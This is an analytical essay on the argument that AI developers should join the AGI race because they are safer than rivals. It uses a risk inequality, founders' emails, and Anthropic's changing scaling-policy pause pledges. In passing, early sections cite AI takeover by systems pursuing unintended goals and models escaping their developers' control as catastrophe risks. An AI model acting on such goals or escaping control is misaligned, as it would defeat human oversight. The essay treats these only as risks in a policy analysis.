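# When every AI developer believes it is the careful one

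## The argument a careful developer gives for joining the race

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI systems at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their main resource is compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. They can use it to serve customers, train stronger models, or research ways to make models less likely to cause harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that all three uses draw on the same chips, so more compute for one leaves less for the others. Most of these companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes as AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well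 as the most competent humans. The paper adds that something far more capable may follow soon after.

Many people in the field think advanced AI could go very badly. In 2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed more than 550 AI researchers. Nearly half thought that high-level machine intelligence, if anyone builds it, would carry at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Grace reported this in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, an essay for TIME in May 2023. That same week, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

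Developers who make this argument fear loss of control most. According to Gan, greater capability makes it likelier that a model will act on unintended goals, and easier for it to escape its developers' control. "Catastrophe" has no agreed threshold, but *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a workable one: an event, or linked set of events, that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad in moral terms.

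A developer who fears that AI could be ruinous could simply choose not to build it. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, compared that option with one that has attracted more money, which is to build a powerful but safe AI before someone else builds a ruinous one. Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, argued that a developer who moves too fast may cause the catastrophe, while one who moves too slowly may be overtaken by someone less cautious. Several AI companies have publicly offered some version of this reasoning, each judging for itself that it is more careful than its rivals.

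### Four premises

The careful-entrant argument is that a developer should join the race because it is safer than whoever would otherwise win. Joining includes staying at the frontier as well as starting there, so an established company needs the argument as much as a new one does. The argument has four premises.

1. Someone will build the system anyway, whether or not this developer takes part.
2. The developer is safer than the counterfactual winner, the company that would have won the race had it stayed out.
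3. Entry gives the developer a real chance of winning, or of setting the standard that the winner follows.
4. Entry adds less risk, by speeding up the race, than it removes.

Overconfidence mainly affects premise 2, which requires a company to compare its own competence, motives and habits with those of rivals whose inner workings it mostly cannot see. It can also affect premise 3, which is a forecast of the company's own success. Premises 1 and 4 are largely about how other people will behave, so a developer can get them wrong without thinking well of itself.

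The second half of premise 3 matters because a company can lose the race and still affect how it ends. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith relied on this argument in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, when he explained his move in November 2025. He argued that an AI company is well placed to do useful things such as modelling good practice in evaluating danger, sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting appropriate regulation. He weighed this against Anthropic's share in worsening race dynamics and shortening timelines, so his modest form of the argument treats premise 4 as a real drawback. He judged the company net positive in expectation, and felt worse when he imagined the current landscape without it, but he wrote that he was less sure of this than he would like.

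### The condition for entry to lower the risk

The premises can be combined in a short inequality. The developer's own catastrophe risk, r, is the probability of catastrophe if it builds the decisive system. R is the average catastrophe risk of the developers who might win if it stayed out, weighted by each one's chance of winning. The developer's safety edge is R − r. Its chance of winning if it enters is q, and c is the risk its entry adds by making everyone go faster.

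If the developer stays out, the total risk is R. If it enters, then with probability q it wins and the risk is r; with probability 1 − q somebody else wins and the risk is still R; and c comes on top either way. So:

Risk with entry = qr + (1 − q)R + c

This is smaller than R only if

q(R − r) > c

The left side is the risk that entry removes, and the right side is the risk it adds. Treating the outcome as dependent only on the winner is a standard simplification. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the race model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016, in which each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, the highest scorer wins, and the winner's safety level alone determines the chance of disaster.

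To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer gives itself a 20% chance of winning. It estimates its rivals' average risk at 30% and its own at 10%, and expects its entry to add 1 percentage point by speeding up the race. Entry then removes 0.2 × (30 − 10) = 4 points of risk and adds 1, so the total falls from 30% to 27%. Now suppose the developer's other estimates are right but its own risk is really 27%. It is still safer than its rivals, but its entry removes only 0.6 points and adds 1, so the total rises to 30.4%.

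| With R = 30% and c = 1 point | Risk removed | Risk added | Total risk after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own view: q = 0.2, r = 10% | 4.0 points | 1 point | 27.0% |
| Its own risk is really 27% | 0.6 points | 1 point | 30.4% |
| Its chance of winning is really 4% | 0.8 points | 1 point | 30.2% |

Joining is therefore justified only if the developer's safety edge over the others exceeds c divided by q, which is 5 points here. A developer with a 1-in-20 chance of winning would need an edge of more than 20 points to justify the same disturbance. It would need less if it expects to do good by setting standards, because the left side would then gain a term for the reduction in risk from rivals who beat it.

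There are two further difficulties with R. First, an average is the right figure only if the entrant takes its chance of winning from all its rivals in proportion to their own chances. Suppose there are two rivals, equally likely to win, with risks of 15% and 45%. An entrant that recruits the same safety-minded researchers and investors as the 15% company may take its whole 20% chance of winning from that company. It then removes 0.2 × (15 − 10) = 1 point of risk instead of 4, which only offsets the 1 point it adds.

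The other difficulty is that some of the danger may not depend on who wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of AI catastrophe:

- a takeover by systems with goals nobody intended
- deliberate misuse by whoever controls an obedient system
- a preventive war to stop a rival getting there
- a collapse under accumulated disruptions
- a gradual drift of power from people to machines

They argue that technical work on making models behave as intended removes only the takeover risk. If 20 of the 30 points in the illustration would remain whichever company won, even a flawless developer could claim an advantage of at most 10 points.

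The argument also depends more on premise 1 than it seems to, because the inequality holds only if someone else is certain to build the system. Suppose instead that the chance is 70%, and that the entrant would go ahead even if nobody else did. In the 70% of cases where someone else builds the system, entry still does 3 points of net good, worth 2.1 points in expectation. In the other 30%, entry creates a 10% risk where there would have been none, which adds 3 points of expected harm. On these numbers, the argument fails if the chance that someone else builds the system is below about 77%.

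*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) uses game theory to derive a term similar to the safety edge. Two players in a winner-takes-all race decide whether to deploy AGI first, and a catastrophe hurts both equally. If the players are equally safe, the loss from a catastrophe lowers the payoffs for leading and following by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. If one player believes it is safer than the other, the choice also depends on what Tan calls the saviour premium, which is the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the gap between the two players' chances of deploying safely. With a single rival, that gap is R − r. It doesn't include c, or q, since whoever deploys first has already won.

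The premium grows with the size of the feared catastrophe, so the player who is most frightened, and rates itself safer, has the strongest reason to hurry. Taken literally, the formula also implies that when the premium exceeds the cost of deployment, the player prefers going first even if the system has no commercial value. This preference depends on what the player believes about the gap, so a mistaken belief produces the same haste as a true one.

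### Why a faster race adds risk

The term c can matter even though one more company among several may look like a small disturbance, because safety knowledge takes time to build. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been, so labs that reach those levels sooner have less safety knowledge when they get there. Three racing labs in the model pass through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research, the period lasts 69 months and the probability falls to about 4%.

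Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model so that racing labs would choose that speed, so those figures don't estimate the real risk. The model does provide a mechanism, and it suggests that the gap between racing and restraint could be far larger than the single point in the illustration. In the model, each lab races harder as the number of labs rises, provided the industry's total hazard at a given research effort stays the same. If each new lab brings its own hazard instead, labs may slow down somewhat as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

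Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point with simpler arithmetic. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it, so less safety work gets done at every step. They also set out a serious counter-argument. Safety researchers need powerful models to study, and may soon need them as assistants, so slowing frontier development would slow safety research as well. If that is right, c is smaller than it looks. They answer that many of the dangers call for laws, treaties and institutions, which better models do little to speed up.

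Speed may not be the only part of c, either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied people in a two-player race game of uncertain length and found that falling behind drove players to develop unsafely. A strong entrant may therefore make other developers less safe by putting them behind.

### Is it a race at all?

*Against racing to AGI* is mainly about states, usually the United States, and the view it attacks is one of national self-interest. Its reconstruction of that view still helps in placing the company version. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind racing:

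- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- Controlling it while competitors do not gives a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
- Some other actor is already racing, or is likely to.

The last of these is close to premise 1. The third resembles premise 2, but it concerns an authoritarian winner, while the careful entrant worries about a careless one. They also distinguish a moral version of the view, on which an actor should race because its victory would be much better for the world. The careful-entrant argument applies that moral version to a company.

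They say the racing view treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. They then revise the payoffs, rating mutual racing lower because of the catastrophic risks, winning alone lower if a narrow lead does not bring domination, and mutual restraint higher if the parties can cooperate and check on each other. The result is a stag hunt, in which holding back is the best choice as long as the other side does too. The payoff numbers only rank the outcomes, so the argument shows what follows from their judgements but does not prove the judgements right.

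Their treatment of premise 1 is more telling. They don't say whether one should race against an opponent who is *certain* to race. Instead, they argue that no actor is certain to, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. In 2025 they saw little sign of a true race among states, citing modest government investment and researchers who moved freely between labs and countries. That evidence applies poorly to companies, several of which were plainly competing already. But companies may also be willing to slow down if their rivals do, which would undercut the premise that a rival "will build it anyway". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and the heads of several rival firms voiced support.

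In TIME, Grace objects to the comparison with an arms race. In a classic arms race, both sides spend heavily and neither gains, but a side that stops spending loses, so each is trapped. The trap depends on there being something to win. With AI, she argues, the winner may be the AI, in which case rushing can be the losing move even for the one who rushes. Whether it is depends on factors the comparison leaves out, including how much going slower improves safety, how much the danger rises when another party speeds up, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, and how others respond. Most of these are questions about c and R − r, and the fact that everyone is racing doesn't answer them. Grace (2026) repeats the point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* for readers who see companies going fast and conclude that it must be in their interest.

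Grace also thinks that people can talk, make commitments, watch whether others keep them, and lobby for rules. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, disagrees with her diagnosis. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he says the AI race is not a coordination problem. If he is right, premise 1 is stronger than Grace thinks, but premises 2 and 4 still need to be defended separately.

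Instead of an arms race, she describes a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by stepping carefully. One person reasons that sprinting might break the ice and drown them all, but that Bob might sprint anyway, and "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob". He may be right about Bob, but by sprinting he still endangers everyone, based on his opinion of his own care and a guess about what Bob would do.

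## What AI companies have said about themselves and their rivals

In Grace's thin-ice analogy, the sprinter compares himself with one rival he can name. AI companies have sometimes done the same, but more often they compare themselves with developers in general, claim to be better by some standard other than safety, or describe their own good intentions without mentioning rivals. These differences matter because premise 2 concerns one company, the counterfactual winner, and a developer can be safer than most of its field without being safer than that company.

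### OpenAI as the alternative to Google

Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind, the oldest of these companies, in 2010, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*. Google bought it in 2014. Shane Legg, another co-founder, put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", as quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

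DeepMind publicly describes itself without comparing itself to anyone else. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes the company as taking "a holistic approach to responsibility and safety" and Microsoft as promising AI that is transparent, reliable and trustworthy. These are statements of intent, and every developer could make them truthfully at the same time.

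OpenAI's founders first compared AI developers in private. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say he thought humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many such messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. The passage from Altman's email contains premises 1 and 2 of the careful-entrant argument and names a rival, but it gives no reason for thinking Google less safe. Its only requirement for the first developer is that it not be Google.

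Musk had his own reason to worry about Google's motives. Yudkowsky and Soares recount that he fell out with Google's co-founder Larry Page over whether human extinction was an acceptable consequence of AI. Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital forms of life. If that was the attitude at the top of Google, Musk's worry was reasonable, but it was about one man's philosophy, which gave Musk little information about how DeepMind's engineers worked.

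A month after his first email, Altman set out a plan. The new group would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the version of the future that seemed safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology. When it was unclear how to use it for the good of the world, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The plan was meant to keep one company from controlling AI, but it would initially have given control to these five people, whom Altman had picked. Musk replied that he agreed with everything.

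By December, when Musk and Altman were exchanging drafts of the founding announcement, the founders' public claim to be better had shifted to ownership and distribution. The drafts describe a non-profit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns", which would keep the power of AI from concentrating in few hands. They don't mention Google. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had told Musk that he wanted to enter the field "as a neutral group". Among themselves, though, the founders still had a particular opponent. On the day of the launch, Musk wrote to the staff that organisations they knew well had them outmanned and outgunned, "but we have right on our side".

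OpenAI's founders soon qualified their commitment to openness. In January 2016, three weeks after the launch, a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, answered that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He considered sharing the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever's argument may well have been correct, since publishing how to build a dangerous system helps careless people too. But anyone outside who judged OpenAI safer because it was open was relying on a policy that its founders already expected to move away from.

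Fear of the rival also made them hurry. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In another message from the litigation, reproduced by The Tech Emails, the writers tell a colleague worried about Hassabis creating "an AGI dictatorship" that they worry about it too. A few days before his complaint about stress, Musk had urged his colleagues to give the company "a high sense of urgency". He thought DeepMind's chance of succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That may be sound advice for winning, but a developer that follows it will also tend to overrate premise 1 and so speed up more than the real competition warrants, which increases the term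 c.

Most of the objections to DeepMind in these emails are about who would control a powerful AI. The danger that nobody would control it is a separate problem, because a company could share power more widely than Google and still be no better at controlling its system.

Competition with Google also affected OpenAI's structure. Before the launch, Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion funding commitment because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. When he sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had strayed from its mission, the company replied with his messages. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) report in *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* that the messages showed he had backed its plans to become a for-profit business and had insisted on raising "billions" to be relevant compared with Google. The founders had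 thought their project better than the alternatives partly because it was free from financial obligation, and the wish to keep up with Google put pressure on that freedom.

In its Charter, which Felstead quotes, OpenAI later made a promise that bears directly on premise 2. The company worried that a late race to AGI would leave no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. The promise is unusual because OpenAI was admitting that the right winner might be someone else. But OpenAI also decides which rivals qualify, and a company that believes it is the most careful will seldom decide that a rival does.

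### Companies founded by people who left OpenAI

Three later developers have founders who came from OpenAI. Of these, Anthropic is the most explicit about why it exists. Members of its founding team had led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety research has to use the most capable models, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and convincing evidence of danger may also have to come from large models. The research therefore needed an institution able to "both work with large models and prioritize safety". OpenAI could already work with large models, so a new company would have to differ by prioritizing safety. Anthropic claims to be safer than the field but names no rival, so readers have to infer any criticism of OpenAI.

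*Core views* also takes premise 4 seriously. Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. As an example of its own restraint, it said that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to deploy Claude only once the gap between it and publicly available systems had narrowed.

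Anthropic made the argument most plainly in January 2026, in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic acknowledged that it was building what might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and called this "a calculated bet". It argued that if powerful AI will arrive whatever Anthropic does, labs that concentrate on safety should be among the leaders, so that the lead doesn't fall "to developers less focused on safety", who are again unnamed.

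Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI to stop Google, came to see OpenAI as a danger too. The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* reports that he has accused Altman of turning it into a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft. In 2023 he founded xAI. His account of why he entered the race, which Yudkowsky and Soares quote from June 2025, relies only on premise 1 and makes no comparison of safety. He said he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to make the film *Terminator* real. Then he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and that he could be either a spectator or a participant, and he said "I'd rather be a participant".

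Sutskever, who had told Musk that the science need not stay open, left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The new company's name is a claim about safety, and it can also be read as a comment on OpenAI.

| Statement | Compared with whom | Premises it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's description of itself | Nobody | None |
| Altman to Musk, May 2015 | A named rival, Google | 1 and 2 |
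| Drafts of OpenAI's announcement, December 2015 | Profit-seeking developers, by the standard of ownership and distribution | A version of 2 |
| Anthropic, *Core views*, 2023 | The field, by implication | 2 and 3, with 4 as an open worry |
| Anthropic, *Claude's Constitution*, 2026 | Unnamed developers "less focused on safety" | 1 (as an "if"), 2 and 3 |
| Musk on entering the race, June 2025 | Nobody | 1 |
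| The name Safe Superintelligence | Nobody named | 2, at most by implication |

None of these statements includes an estimate of how much safer a company is than its rivals. The best-known number from a company head is Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, but that covers AI as a whole. It doesn't separate Anthropic's r from its rivals' R, and entry depends on the difference between the two.

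OpenAI's founders set it up as a careful alternative to Google, and within a decade several of them or their colleagues had set up alternatives to OpenAI. This does not prove that anyone was wrong, since OpenAI might have been safer than Google, and Anthropic safer than OpenAI. But the careful-entrant argument holds only if a developer is safer when somebody builds the decisive system, which may be many years after the founding. Founders who call their company the careful one are therefore partly predicting how an organisation that doesn't exist yet will behave. In 2015, Altman and Musk could know their own intentions, but not how much money the race would require, who would leave, or what those who remained would do under pressure.

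### How Anthropic changed its pledge to pause

Anthropic tried to make its future behaviour more predictable with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules that requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels and promised to "pause the scaling" or delay new models whenever it could build models but could not yet meet their safety requirements. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

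In that version, Anthropic rejected the comparison on which the careful-entrant argument depends. It said in a footnote that it would leave out other companies' language models when it measured how much danger its own models added. The fact that others' models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic might loosen the rules, after consulting governments, only if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. A commercial rival with weaker safeguards would not have met that description.

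Anthropic presented its pledge to pause as independent of what others did. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its submission to the British government, described the company's rules as ones "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps their most notable aspect. Under version 2.2 of the rules, from May 2025, Anthropic would still "pause training until" the next level of security was in place if a model in training proved as capable as one that needed that level.

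Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the old policy's unconditional promise, which had aimed to bring the risk from Anthropic's models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version gives a collective action problem as the reason. Anthropic argued that society faces the combined risk from all developers, and that if one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the more careful companies would no longer be in a position to study safety. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations.

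An appendix sets out what remains of the promise to delay. That promise covers "highly capable" models, a threshold Anthropic ties to AI that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
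- **Everyone else is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic makes no promise to delay if at least one competitor is close behind and hasn't shown that it is safe, which is the situation where the careful-entrant argument applies. The first two promises also don't apply when Anthropic is uncertain about its competitors, because both require clear or strong evidence. The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information and have to use its best judgement.

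The earlier illustration, in which a developer rated its own risk at 10% and its rivals' at 30%, can be used to compare the two policies if a long pause is treated as leaving the race. A rule like the one in version 1.0 would make the developer stop, because hardly anyone would accept a 10% risk. Under the reasoning of version 3.0, the developer considers whether stopping would make the world safer. It continues, because by its own estimates total risk is 27% if it stays in the race and 30% if it leaves. If the developer's own risk is really 27%, the old rule still stops it, but the new reasoning lets it continue and add to the danger as long as it believes the 10% figure. The accuracy of a company's self-assessment therefore matters much more under the new policy.

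Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the change that did not concern its rivals. It said it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, because quick tests could no longer show that the risk was low and slower studies did not show that it was high. It also said that governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that some of the higher requirements might be impossible for any company to meet alone: a RAND report described the strongest level of security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, as "currently not possible". The company counted it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, which is evidence for the part of premise 3 about setting standards that others follow.

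The old rules may also have discouraged honesty. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that passing a higher threshold would have triggered very burdensome measures or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had passed it. A promise is worth less than it seems if it gives a company a reason to understate its own risks. This is a better argument for the rewrite than the one about careless rivals, because it holds even if the rivals are just as careful.

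Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published the day the new policy was released. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He granted that people had easily come away with the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post argued that if the commitment had always depended on what others did, Anthropic could have written that, and that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a massive change. Version 1.0 allowed for revision, but its wording supports the commenter because it ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse.

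Anthropic has since softened the new text slightly. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated July 2026, keeps the condition about a significant lead but also says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic added that sentence in April and describes it as mostly a clarification.

### Belief, interest and afterthought

People at these companies may simply believe what they say. They may believe it partly because it suits them, or they may have decided to build AI and found the reason later.

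The early emails are fair evidence that Altman and Musk were sincere. Altman wrote his line about Google to Musk alone, more than six months before OpenAI existed, so he wasn't defending the company. Musk mentioned his stress about DeepMind in a message about salaries. But Altman was also writing to a possible backer, and Musk later promised to cover whatever part of the $1 billion others didn't provide. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that in 2015 an executive could call AI a threat to the world and raise tens of millions of dollars from funders who believed it more sincerely than the executive did.

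Yudkowsky and Soares's main explanation for why people build AI is more ordinary. People who start companies tend to overestimate their chances, which is partly why they start them. People also get used to risk. Engineers aim for less than a 1-in-100,000 chance that a bridge will suffer a serious structural failure in fifty years, while AI researchers discuss double-digit percentage chances of catastrophe in conversation. And people become attached to a hopeful idea that seems to make the hard part easy. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people who thought controlling superintelligence was truly hard did not found AI companies, so the founders are those who convinced themselves it would be all right, and they can say so sincerely.

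The influence of self-interest on a company's beliefs is easier to see when those beliefs change over time. Anthropic held back its first model in 2022. According to a critic in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, its leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. It then released models that it described as advancing the frontier, and in 2026 it made its pledge to pause conditional. Both changes served its commercial interest. Beliefs shaped by self-interest would produce this pattern, but so would a real increase in competition. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on *Core views*, objected in particular that the company had said nothing about the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of whom would face enormous pressure to speed up. He thought that if Anthropic expected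 to resist that pressure, it needed to explain how. Anthropic did concede in *Core views* that "perhaps we're biased by our work", but it applied that caution to its forecast of rapid AI progress and not to its judgement that it was safer than others.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the China argument as an example of a reason found afterwards. Some AI researchers, when asked why they are building something so dangerous, answer that otherwise China will do it first. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people did not say this when OpenAI began, and that anyone who really feared both outcomes would at least have raised the idea of a treaty. The emails support the first point, since the rival in 2015 was Google. But they also count against the idea that the whole argument is an afterthought, because "It's going to happen anyway" was in Altman's first message and only the name of the rival has changed.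 The argument may have outlasted that change because it is a good general argument, or because people would have made it about any rival.

Musk's remark doesn't fit well with any of this, because he hardly offers a justification. He said he thought AI would probably be good for humanity, and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be: "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". That reason would apply even if xAI were the least careful developer in the world. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think it explains most labs' behavior, or even all of Musk's.

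Yudkowsky and Soares also propose that many founders never felt the danger they described. They argue that someone who predicts AI will probably end the world, and adds that there will be great companies in the meantime, shows none of the horror that the prediction should bring. This is the weakest part of their account, because people joke about things that frighten them, and a joke reveals little about what someone feels. They offer it as a guess, informed by earlier conversations with many of the founders. They also take the strong position that building superintelligence would kill everyone, no matter who built it. If they are right, every developer's r is close to 1, the safety edge is close to zero, and it makes little difference whether the founders were sincere about being careful.

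Anthropic replies that developing a technology it fears is a bet rather than a contradiction, and a bet can be reasonable even if it turns out badly. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. The company now promises regular public reports on the risks of its models. It also requires review by outsiders with no financial interest in the company in certain cases, mainly when a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information. This answers the charge that Anthropic is the only judge of its own safety, although how well it does so depends on whether the reviews take place and what Anthropic does when a reviewer disagrees.

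The inequality for entry does not include a developer's motives, and a sincere company may have a higher risk (say, 27%) than a cynical one (say, 10%). But motives do affect how much an outsider should learn from what the company says. A developer that wants to continue will call itself careful whether or not it is, so the claim should barely change anyone's estimate of its risk. Outsiders can learn more from actions that require the company to give something up, such as keeping a finished model off the market or promising to stop even if competitors carry on. Anthropic had such a promise in place until February 2026.

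## How many developers can be right that they are safer

Nielsen, in *How AI Labs Proliferate*, jokes that there are 14 competing AI labs until somebody decides they can't trust any of them with superintelligence and must build it themselves, which makes 15. He adds that "we're the responsible ones" is each lab's founding mythology. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can't Fire*, similarly says that the chief executives don't trust each other, while "each thinks he's the safe pair of hands".

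Developers' beliefs that they are safer can contradict one another only when they compare themselves with one another. The charge that most of them must be wrong depends on such a contradiction. According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026), the founders of the biggest labs often pitched themselves as safer and less greedy than earlier tech leaders. They could all be right about that, because they were comparing themselves with people outside the group.

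### Four claims

A developer that calls itself safer than its rivals could mean any of these:

- We are the safest.
- We are safer than the median developer, the one in the middle of a ranking by risk.
- We are safer than the average, meaning the mean of all the developers' catastrophe risks.
- We are safer than the least careful developer.

The table counts how many of five developers could truthfully make each claim, using invented risks. The average risk is 20% in both columns.

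| Claim | Risks of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% | Risks of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The safest | 1 | 0 (four tie) |
| Safer than the median | 2 | 0 |
| Safer than the average | 2 | 4 |
| Safer than the least careful | 4 | 4 |

If five developers each say they are the safest, at least four are wrong, but if each says it is safer than the least careful of the five, perhaps only one is wrong. "Safer than average" can be almost as easy to satisfy, because one very dangerous company can raise the average risk above the level of all the others. *Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) gives an example with test scores. If one person in ten scores 0 and the other nine score 50, those nine all beat the mean of 45.

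With only two companies, as in Tan's model, all four claims are equivalent, so if each company believes it is safer than the other, at least one is mistaken.

These counts show how many developers can be right, but a larger number can reasonably believe they are safer. Benoît and Dubra imagine a population of drivers divided equally among three skill levels, with an 80%, 40% or 0% chance of causing an accident in a given period. No driver knows their own level. After one period, 60% of the drivers have had no accident. Each of them can infer a 5-in-9 chance of being in the top third and an accident risk of about 22%, compared with 40% for the whole population. So 60% of drivers have good reason to think they are better than average, although some of them are poor drivers who got lucky.

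If everyone knew their own skill exactly, no majority could rationally place itself above the median. Benoît and Dubra also prove that, in a large population of rational people, the share who hold a belief about their rank, multiplied by how sure they are, can't exceed the share for whom the belief is true. For example, at most a third of developers could rationally be 60% sure that they are among the safest fifth. If all developers were equally sure of this, their confidence couldn't rationally exceed 20%.

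The published version, *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011), concludes that better-than-average ratings alone cannot prove overconfidence. A majority of AI developers could reasonably lean towards thinking themselves safer than most, though they could not all reasonably be sure of it. Later experiments by Benoit, Dubra and Moore, reported in *Does the better-than-average effect show that people are overconfident?*, did find some overconfidence that the 2011 paper's account can't explain.

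### The claim that justifies entry

For the careful-entrant argument to hold, a developer must be safer than the one that would probably win in its place, and by enough to outweigh the risk its entry adds. This requirement differs slightly from all four claims. In the earlier illustration, a company with a 20% chance of winning, whose entry added 1 point of risk, had to be 5 points safer.

Suppose that each of the five developers in the first column has that 20% chance. The safest has a risk of 10% and its rivals average 22.5%, so its edge is 12.5 points. The second safest has an edge of 6.25 points, and the middle one has none. Two of the five can therefore justify taking part, given that the others do.

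Now suppose the 30% developer is far ahead, with an 80% chance of winning, while the other four have 5% each. All four are right that they are safer than the probable winner. But a company with a 5% chance of winning needs a safety edge of 20 points to justify entering, and even the safest has only about 18. So being safer doesn't justify entry for any of the four, unless they also expect to reduce risk by influencing the winner.

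Being safer than the worst developer reduces risk only if the worst developer would otherwise win. In the second column, the four 10% companies are safer only than the 60% company. If that company is too incompetent to finish, each of the four would displace an equally safe developer, so its entry would remove no risk and would add some by speeding up the race.

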